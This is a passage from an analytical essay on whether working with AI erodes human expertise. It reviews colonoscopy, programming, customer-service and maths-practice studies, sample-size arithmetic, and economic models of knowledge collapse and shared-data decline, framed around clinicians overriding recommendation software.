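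Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The other seven were still developing, with between 100 and 1,000 each. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies for the study. The researchers measured the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, whether or not it is an adenoma, so this measure doesn't require a laboratory examination.

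| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

While the less experienced doctors had AI, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high as before, after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors did no better with it. Neither group's odds changed by a statistically significant amount between the first phase and the last (the odds ratio was 0.93 for experienced doctors and 1.03 for the others).

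The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% in the last phase almost entirely because of changes in how many procedures each doctor did, so the rise doesn't show that they kept more than half of their improvement. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If every doctor had kept exactly the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have been 35.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for these differences between doctors.

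Skill may have changed even where a study finds no significant change. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that is compatible with a later rate anywhere between about 23% and 31%. A fall as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in this group, but a fall of four or five points remains possible. For the less experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of almost seven.

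This study had no comparison group either, and it lasted much longer than the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' procedures took place an average of 6.8 months after they joined the study in the first phase, and 23.8 months after in the last. They might well have improved over that time without AI, in which case a stable rate could conceal some harm.

### Three years at one centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients whose colonoscopies used AI with 2,356 similar patients whose colonoscopies did not. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed these colonoscopies.

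The study excluded novices and grouped the remaining doctors by their detection rate before the AI was introduced, not by years of experience. High detectors had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients, and low detectors in fewer.

The researchers tracked each group over time with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has a total of +5. If the doctor's detection rate then fell below 25% and stayed there, the total would start to fall.

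In procedures without AI, the high detectors continued to improve, and the low detectors did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also states that detection in the Polish study fell most among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

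The matching makes the patients with and without AI more alike, but there is no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, because all the doctors worked in both kinds of room. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that improvement could outweigh a loss caused by AI.

The matching may also have been imperfect. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found more large adenomas and more cancers in the group without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the numbers were small, with 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers were also about 2 cm across on average, so a marker on the screen, or the lack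 of one, would be unlikely to make a doctor miss them. They think the groups probably differed in ways that the records don't show. That is plausible, but it also makes the comparison less reliable than the matching suggests.

### Why the results differ

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the Polish study to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it completely. If AI makes people less attentive for a while, the effect would be strongest in Poland and would fade in Norway. The last Norwegian phase lasted months, so a brief dip at the beginning would hardly affect the average.

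This can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI but didn't get worse over time. The difference in what the studies measured may matter as much. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI overlook mainly tiny growths, this would show up in the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this.

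The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little for it to weaken their skills. It didn't raise their detection rate, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

Chance may also explain part of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. A rough comparison of the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 with the 0.93 for experienced Norwegian doctors gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference is not clearly significant, even though only one of the two results is statistically significant on its own.

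The evidence remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on how clinicians perform alone after using AI. The three studies make it plausible that some experienced doctors find fewer adenomas on days without AI once they start using it on other days. They don't show that the decline is permanent.

### How many procedures a test needs

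The number of procedures needed depends on how large a fall the researchers want to detect. Let p₁ be the detection rate before AI and p₂ the rate afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of procedures in each group must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives

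n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

The Polish study compared groups of 795 and 648 procedures, which gave it about a 75% chance of detecting a fall of this size. That is reasonable, although the researchers hadn't calculated a sample size beforehand.

The number of procedures needed rises quickly for smaller changes, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues wanted to detect a change from 30% to 35% and aimed for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group. The standard calculation gives 1,376, twice as many, so their target was large enough only for the two groups combined. In the last phase, experienced doctors performed 1,045 procedures and the others performed 476.

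Adding a comparison group further increases the number of procedures needed, because researchers have to estimate two changes instead of one, and the uncertainty in both affects the result. If the rate stayed at 28.4% among doctors without AI and fell to 22.4% among those with it, a study would need about 1,700 procedures in each of the four sets (users and non-users, before and after), or about 6,800 in total. A simple before-and-after comparison would need about 1,640. These figures assume that procedures are independent. If some doctors' skills decline and others' don't, researchers will need more doctors as well as more procedures.

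A single hospital could make the simple before-and-after comparison if it collected records for long enough. The Polish centres averaged about 200 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI was introduced, and about 160 without AI in the three months after. At those rates, one centre would need records from the year before the introduction and the 15 months after it. Its patients, equipment and staff might change over that time, and without a comparison group it couldn't estimate how much those changes affected the result.

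The test is nearly useless for assessing a single doctor. The Polish doctors averaged 42 colonoscopies each before AI and 34 without it afterwards, so testing one of them would require almost five years of records from before AI and six years from after. With a more realistic 100 procedures in each period, a hospital could reliably detect only a fall from 28.4% to below 13%.

The Norwegian figures show that an individual doctor's results can be misleading. One experienced doctor's figure fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% after it, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, but neither change is statistically significant on its own. A manager who disciplined the first doctor for deskilling and promoted the second for improving would mostly be responding to chance.

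Hospitals therefore need to pool their results. A large American study shows that a big enough sample is achievable. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a comparison of 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI with 97 that did not, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The reported result is for doctors working with AI, so it does not measure deskilling. But if the 42 facilities switched the AI off on randomly selected days, researchers could compare their doctors' unassisted detection with that of the 547 doctors at the control facilities and subtract the changes that affected everyone.

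### Pilots and accountants

Colonoscopy mostly tests one skill, noticing something on a screen. Research on other occupations suggests that automation may affect some skills much more than others.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots' manual skills were largely intact, but they had more trouble with reasoning tasks such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more. One explanation is that pilots retain well-practised movements, but get no practice in working out where the aircraft is when they only watch the computer navigate.

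The simulator tests had no baseline from before the pilots used automation, so they show which skills were weak but not how much skill the pilots had lost. Manual skills may decline too. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that too much automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

Overruling a system depends more on reasoning than on manual skill. A clinician has to keep track of the patient's condition, notice that the recommendation doesn't fit and work out an alternative. If the pattern in pilots also holds for clinicians, a hospital could find that its doctors carry out procedures as well as ever, yet fail to notice that they have become less able to challenge the software.

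Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that relied on software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The accountants' loss of skill became visible only when the firm stopped using the software and they had to do the work themselves. Until then, the accounts still got done, and the firm's output showed no sign of the loss.

The Polish doctors still inspected every bowel themselves, with or without markers on the screen, and had regular days without AI. The accountants, by contrast, had handed over the task itself, so they had far less opportunity to practise it. This makes a lasting loss of skill more likely in the accounting firm. But the evidence for it is a case study of one organisation, with no test of the accountants from before the software arrived, so nobody can say how large the decline was.

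The case also shows the risk of waiting for a breakdown to find out whether staff have lost skill. A firm can discover the same weakness by switching off its software for a small, planned part of the work, while it still has the software to fall back on.

### Skill loss from learning on override records

These studies measure the effects of working with automation, or what becomes visible when it is taken away. None measures skill loss caused by learning from override records. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies overrode the AI whenever they ignored a marker on something harmless, but none of the researchers reports using those decisions to retrain it.

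To isolate the effect of learning from overrides, researchers would have to compare two groups of hospitals that use the same software. Developers would regularly retrain the software on the staff's overrides in one group and leave it unchanged in the other. Staff in both groups would take tests without the software before and after the study. A third group of hospitals without the software would show how much skill people lose by using it at all.

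Such a study would probably have to be very large. If using AI reduced detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, and retraining on overrides reduced it by a further two points, to 20.4%, researchers would need about 6,600 procedures per group to detect the additional fall. They might need fewer if they tested staff on recorded cases with known answers, because everyone would face the same cases and the researchers could include as many difficult ones as they liked.

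## Whether newcomers learn enough to overrule the system

The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learnt to find growths long before their hospitals introduced AI. Someone who starts work with the software already in place may finish training without learning to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

The nurse practitioner referred his patient because he had never started an SGLT2 inhibitor himself. If the software gave him the dose and a list of blood tests, he could start the drug safely in most patients, who would get it weeks sooner. But the software will eventually recommend it for someone who shouldn't have it, and he would have to recognise a worrying result to reject the recommendation for a good reason. The internist can do this because she has prescribed the drug many times, checked the results and occasionally had to stop it. The nurse practitioner might never do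 enough of that work to learn the same thing.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire a skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that studying finished work is no substitute. If they are right, a system could learn a great deal from the internist's overrides without passing on to newcomers her ability to make them. Their argument is theoretical, though, and some evidence from workplaces suggests otherwise.

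### Why never-skilling is hard to detect

Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they use the software, but newcomers have no earlier performance to compare. If a newcomer does badly without the software, it may have kept him from learning, but poor teaching or too little time could also explain the result. It is more useful to compare him with similar newcomers who learnt without the software, though they become harder to find as more workplaces adopt it.

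A supervisor can learn little about newcomers' own skill from their ordinary work, because they do it with the software's help. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong. Newcomers who trained without the software reject 60% of the wrong ones, those who trained with it reject 10%, and neither group rejects any correct ones. The first group then decides correctly in 96% of cases and the second in 91%. A supervisor would have to check about 380 cases from each group to detect this difference reliably, according to the formula used for colonoscopies. If every case contained a known error, about a dozen cases from each group would be enough. The second group would override only 1% of all recommendations, which a manager could again mistake for a sign of good software.

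Data on how people use AI at work have a similar weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they come mostly from people who are already skilled, and don't show who is learning what. Gaps in learning also take years to show. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a junior programmer who learnt too little in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035.

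Newcomers' own reports are only limited evidence of whether they are learning, because people often misjudge their own ability. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI. They may well be right. But *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students, at least 95% of whom overestimated how well they had examined simulated patients.

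Tsim and colleagues also distinguish never-skilling from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a real one. They cite an experiment in which medical students made less accurate diagnoses with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. A never-skilled clinician would mostly accept bad advice, but a mis-skilled one might also confidently reject good advice, and a developer could mistake her overrides for expertise.

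### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured learning directly in an experiment with 52 programmers. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Both groups received written instructions and could search the web. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

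The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a fairly large effect. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. Shen and Tamkin also put the gap at 17%, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

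The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to what a useful override requires. Shen and Tamkin think participants learnt this skill from their own mistakes. The median participant without the assistant ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with it. Some errors came from misusing Trio, so people had to understand the library to fix them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the comparison between question types, and the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

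The participants were new to the Trio library, but more than half had at least seven years' programming experience. Beginners might learn even less with an assistant, because they know too little to question its code, or they might benefit more from its explanations. The participants also received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the following week. The research took place at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

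### Which ways of using the assistant preserved learning

The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of those with the assistant into six groups.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
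| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People in the first three groups all used the assistant to understand the library, and they scored about as well as those who had no assistant, or better. Those in the first group worked almost exactly like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions. Copying the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it.

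These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. People who ask about concepts may be better programmers or more curious, and might have scored well anyway. The table is a good source of ideas for training, but only an experiment that assigned people to different approaches could show which ones work. The approach in the first row is the most relevant to a clinical system, which also gives its answer first. A newcomer could then ask why it recommended that drug for that patient. However, only two participants worked this way.

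### Giving up sooner when the help is gone

Learners also need the patience to work on a problem they can't immediately solve. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on this with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fractions and one used reading comprehension. Half the participants practised with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

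| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Cohen's d for problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, presumably because people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from the assistant. The AI group therefore kept more of its weakest members. The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions, because the researchers used a test taken before anyone had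 help to decide whom to exclude. The gap was six percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment.

In each experiment, the extra skipped problems equal about half the gap in problems solved. People may therefore have solved fewer problems partly because they were less willing to try, although some may have skipped problems they couldn't have solved anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. If that happens to clinicians, even those with enough skill could make fewer useful overrides, because working out an alternative takes more effort than accepting a recommendation.

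In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people without AI. This fits the pattern among the programmers. But the participants who had the assistant and didn't use it solved 89%. The assistant can't have improved their arithmetic if they didn't use it, so people who chose different approaches probably differed in other ways too, even though their scores on the first test were similar.

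These adults had presumably learnt fractions at school, so the experiments are better evidence about effort than about never-skilling. Practice and testing together took about 15 minutes, and nobody retested the participants the next day. Some longer studies found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates learning React, a tool for building websites. Those who relied more on AI gained less skill, but they may also have relied on it because they were struggling.

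### A system that passed on good practice

The strongest contrary evidence comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' questions about a large company's software. Of these, 1,636 got an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, along with how each one ended and whether the agent was a top performer. Like learning from override records, this training is meant to capture expertise from everyday work, but it did not rely on disagreements with a system.

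Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%, and their messages came to resemble those of their best colleagues. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling the newcomers' progress a learning curve, because the newcomers may only have been following the assistant's suggestions.

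Software outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours gave the researchers a partial test of how agents performed without the assistant. If an outage happened a month after an agent had started using the assistant, the agent's chats were hardly shorter than before it was introduced. After three months, they were noticeably shorter. Agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start improved quickly, while those who had ignored most of them showed no improvement during outages. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, takes the outages as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce.

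That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers knew how long each chat lasted during an outage but not whether the agent solved the problem, and an agent who gives up also finishes quickly. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages and only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. It would be odd if agents improved more without the assistant than with it, so the chats during outages may have been different. The agents who followed more suggestions may have learnt more because they followed them, or because they were keener to improve.

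The agents also got regular practice without help. Even on a normal day, the assistant offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats. Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they got, so they constantly had to decide which ones were worth using. Newcomers might learn less from a system that makes a recommendation in every case and is usually right.

Even so, this study followed real workers for months, and it suggests that newcomers can learn from other people's recorded expertise. Research on calculators also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using them improved students' problem-solving skills. They leave open whether generative AI will be different, since it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

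### Learning to follow and learning to disagree

A support agent can learn a lot by copying good replies. If the assistant suggests asking another question before diagnosing the fault, the agent tries it and sees within minutes how the customer responds. The same question will be useful in many later chats, even without the assistant.

To overrule a system, a person has to recognise when its usual advice is wrong. Following the advice can teach a clinician when an SGLT2 inhibitor is normally suitable, but it gives her little practice at spotting exceptions. Feedback is also slower and less clear than in a chat. If she follows a bad recommendation and the patient goes into hospital two months later, she may never hear about it or connect it with the drug.

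The customer-service assistant also made this part of the job easier by giving no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, so the agents didn't have to work out for themselves that the problem was outside its range. A clinical system that always names a drug would leave that judgement to the clinician.

Even skilled people may follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. The best agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although the quality of their conversations fell slightly. They may not have noticed the difference, or may have decided that an adequate reply was enough.

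Evidence from programming suggests that newcomers are particularly likely to accept flawed work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The quality of less experienced users' code improved when they lost access. One possible reason is that they had been accepting code whose faults they couldn't recognise. However, the study didn't measure what they had learnt.

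The two kinds of learning aren't entirely separate, because an agent who has learnt what a good reply looks like may be better at spotting a bad one. The customer-service study can't show whether this happened, because the researchers didn't measure how well agents rejected wrong suggestions. A company could test this by giving new agents past chats that include some deliberately wrong suggestions, and comparing those who had trained with the assistant to those who had not.

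### What short experiments can show

Because the researchers assigned the AI assistants at random, the short experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce what people learn from a task, or how hard they try immediately afterwards. This can help an employer decide how to introduce a new tool, but it doesn't show that someone who uses AI throughout her training will become a worse doctor or programmer.

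A small loss could grow if each stage of training builds on the last. A programmer who doesn't understand Trio may struggle with everything that depends on it. But the loss could also disappear when her program breaks on the job and she has to learn how it works. AI might even speed up her development by letting her attempt harder problems earlier, as some developers in Choudhuri's survey reported. An experiment that ends after an hour can't show which of these happens.

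Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which do more of the work on their own, to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does. Their results on delegation make this plausible, but they didn't test such agents.

### A cohort study of newcomers

A better test would follow newcomers from their first week until they work independently, which in medicine might take three to five years. Researchers would randomly assign training hospitals to use the software from the start or to introduce it later, and test the trainees at the beginning and then once a year. They should also try to test trainees who leave, because those who struggle may be the most likely to go.

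The trainees would first decide a set of recorded cases with the software switched off. They would then decide other cases with the software's recommendations, some of which would be wrong. The researchers would count how many wrong and how many correct recommendations each trainee rejected. Trainees should also explain their decisions, since some might reject a wrong recommendation for a bad reason.

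Suppose trainees who learnt without the software reject 60% of the wrong recommendations and those who learnt with it reject 50%. The colonoscopy formula gives about 384 decisions per group, but this assumes that every decision is independent. Decisions by the same trainee tend to be alike, so the researchers would have to multiply this number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong recommendations each trainee sees and ρ measures how alike one trainee's decisions are. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The study would then need about 1,114 decisions, or 56 trainees, in each group. If 30% dropped out, it would have to start with 80 per group. It would need still more because trainees at the same hospital have the same teachers and patients.

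Researchers may be unable to withhold useful software from some hospitals for years. They could instead compare trainees who finished just before a hospital introduced the software with those who started just after, and use hospitals that introduced it at other times to account for changes in teaching or patients. This design is weaker than a randomised study, but it would provide a comparison group trained without the software, which studies of newcomers otherwise lack. Hospitals would have to test their current trainees before introducing the software, because they can't recreate that group later.

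To isolate the effect of learning from override records, the researchers could add a group of hospitals with regularly retrained software, as in the study proposed for experienced staff. They should give all the trainees the same test cases, including errors that the retrained software no longer makes. This would test whether trainees at those hospitals could recognise such errors despite having had fewer chances to see them.

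## Who pays to keep expertise alive

Even if regularly working without the software keeps doctors able to correct it, their hospital may not find this worth paying for. Suppose five hospitals use the same model, and its developer retrains it on overrides from all of them. One hospital spends 100 a year on having its doctors practise without the software. It gains 60 because they catch more errors. Their better corrections also improve the model, which is worth 20 to each of the other four hospitals. The total benefit of 140 exceeds the cost, but the hospital that pays loses 40.

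The 80 that goes to the other hospitals is an *externality*, an effect on people who had no part in the decision. If all five hospitals paid for practice, each would get 60 from its own doctors and 80 from everyone else's, a net gain of 40. But a hospital that stopped paying would still get the 80 and save the 100. Each hospital therefore does best by letting the others pay, and if they all do so, none of them gains.

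Only the 80 depends on learning from override records. If the developer never retrained the model, the practice would be worth 60 and wouldn't justify its cost even for the five hospitals together. Retraining the model on the records can therefore make it more worthwhile to keep doctors skilled, even if the improved software gives them fewer chances to practise in their ordinary work.

A company that owned all five hospitals would pay for the practice, because it would receive the whole 140. Separate hospitals could make a deal in which the other four each contributed 12, and all five would then each be ahead by 8. However, each of the four would prefer the other three to pay, and it is hard to tell whose corrections improved the model. The developer could instead offer a discount to hospitals that keep their doctors in practice. It shouldn't pay for each override, because staff could then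 earn money by rejecting good recommendations.

Three recent economic models describe how a whole profession or economy could spend too little on expertise for similar reasons. The models are theoretical and include some illustrative numbers, but they don't measure how much skill AI has destroyed.

### Good advice and shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor needs to know how heart failure drugs work and whether a given patient's kidneys can tolerate one. Working through a difficult case teaches her something about both. What she learns about the disease can eventually help other doctors, but she doesn't consider that benefit when she decides how much effort to put in.

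If AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to work through the case herself. Her decision may be better than before, but she adds less to what the profession knows. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce this to a simple equation:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge this year and G′ is the stock next year. A share δ of the stock goes out of date each year, e is people's average effort, and λ measures how much that effort adds. Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1. An effort of 0.8 then keeps the stock at 0.8, because the profession loses and gains 0.08 each year. If AI reduces effort to 0.5, the stock drops to 0.77 the next year and keeps falling towards 0.5.

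The decline may continue, because people with more general knowledge learn more from each case. As this knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding and falls further. In the worst outcome, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, general knowledge disappears. The AI's advice may still be accurate, but people no longer understand enough to use it.

This result depends mainly on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves. A collapse is unlikely if a 10% improvement in accuracy reduces effort by 1%, but happens much more easily if it reduces effort by 20%. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the original paper doesn't estimate this figure. It probably varies between professions. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), where training is mandatory, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it.

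People might also spend the time they save on harder problems. An internist who spends less time on routine prescriptions could study her unusual patients and teach colleagues what she finds. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism would fail if this happened systematically. In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. It therefore leaves out older doctors who teach younger ones and people who study for pleasure.

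The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions where access to it was restricted. The drop doesn't show whether programmers are reasoning less or doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis.

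The problem would be less serious if AI produced general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues find that some knowledge would then survive even in the worst case, but their main conclusions still hold unless AI can fully replace human effort in producing that knowledge.

Their policy proposal follows from a trade-off between better decisions now and less knowledge later. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the benefit to society from AI with accuracy a is

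W(a) = S(a) − D × (G₀ − G(a))

S(a) is the value of better decisions, G₀ − G(a) is the knowledge lost and D is the value of each unit of knowledge. Suppose raising accuracy from 80% to 90% improves decisions by 5 and loses knowledge worth 3, while raising it from 90% to 95% improves decisions by 2 and loses knowledge worth 4. The best accuracy is then about 90%. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a two-stage policy, which the MIT Stone Center summarises as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personalised advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

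In medicine, a cap would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice, and Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically infeasible. Sharing human knowledge more effectively is a much more attractive policy. In the model, it always makes people better off and reduces the risk of collapse. Override records could help if their lessons reach other clinicians. If a hospital uses the internist's explanation only to retrain the software, it makes the advice more accurate and may further discourage learning. The hospital could also send the explanation to her colleagues.

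### Weaker skill and weaker data

Acemoglu and colleagues treat AI's accuracy as given, so a decline in human skill doesn't make the AI worse in their model. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) includes that effect. Workers build skill by doing tasks themselves, and AI learns from a shared record of what they have done. Of the three models, this is the closest to learning from override records, although it doesn't separate overrides from acceptances.

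In slightly simplified notation, a worker's skill changes according to

1/s′ = ρ² / (s + (1 − α)l + αcl) + 1/h

Here s is her skill this year, measured by how precisely she can judge the right action, and s′ is her skill next year. She delegates a share α of her work to AI. She learns l if she does all the work herself, but only a fraction c of that if she delegates it all. The other two terms, ρ and h, describe how fast changes in the world make her knowledge obsolete. With Cai's figures, a newcomer with a skill of 13.5 reaches about 14.4 after a year of unaided work, but only 13.7 if she delegates everything. In the long run, people who always work unaided reach 29.6, while those who delegate everything settle at about 16.4.

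Low-skilled workers gain the most from AI, so they use it the most and learn the least. Some never become skilled enough to want to work without it, which is the trap the paper's title refers to.

The shared data suffers as well. Let Q be the quality of that data and a the new information that AI generates by itself. The share of new information in a worker's recorded decision is

l / (s + l) if she works unaided, and a / (s + Q + a) if she delegates

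For a newcomer, these shares are about 7% and 0.25%. The model squares them, so her unaided decision adds roughly 750 times as much to the data as a delegated one. The delegated decision mostly repeats information the system already had. Accepting a recommendation can add similarly little, especially if the clinician does so without thinking.

The table gives Cai's long-run results when every worker starts as a novice. The last column shows what an imaginary planner would choose who accounts for how each person's work affects the data everyone uses.

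| | Before AI | With AI, no intervention | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated to AI | 0% | 88% | 39% |
| Average skill | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Quality of shared data | 34.5 | 18.1 | 27.4 |

Better algorithms don't solve the problem in this model. When Cai makes the AI twenty times more efficient at processing data, the quality of the shared data stays at 18.1 without intervention, because workers delegate almost everything and produce little that is new.

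The planner's choice raises welfare by 12.3% in the long run, but the gain falls to 0.3% once Cai counts the years in which people give up useful help to rebuild their skills. With newcomers of mixed ability, the same adjustment reduces the gain from 5.9% to 1.5%. The case for intervention is therefore much weaker than it looks from the long-run gains alone.

The trap depends on the assumption that people learn far less when they delegate. Cai sets c at 0.25, based partly on short experiments, including Shen and Tamkin's test of programmers learning a new library. The way Cai converts those results into annual figures is questionable. In one experiment, students with ChatGPT learnt 83% as much as others over a month. Cai compounds this over 12 months and gets 11%. But someone who learns 83% as much every month has learnt 83% as much after a year, unless falling behind also makes her learn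 more slowly.

Without compounding, the three experiments that Cai converts give values of c between 0.49 and 0.84. Cai reports that when c is 0.75, the split between high-skilled and low-skilled workers has already faded, although the planner would still reduce AI use to improve the data. Cai also cites the Polish colonoscopy study as support and says it assigned AI randomly, but it was observational.

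The effect on data can reverse if AI produces better data than people do. Cai's companion paper, *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. More use of such a system improves its data, so a government should subsidise it. The paper estimates that new data from current generative AI has 8% of the quality of human data. This estimate comes from experiments that repeatedly trained models on their own output, and it may not apply to models that learn from checked results.

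Cai acknowledges that the mechanism is weaker where people can verify outcomes regardless of who made the decision. In medicine, a developer can learn from a patient's blood pressure a month later even if the clinician accepted the recommended drug. But the developer can't learn how well another drug would have worked if neither the software nor the clinicians ever choose it.

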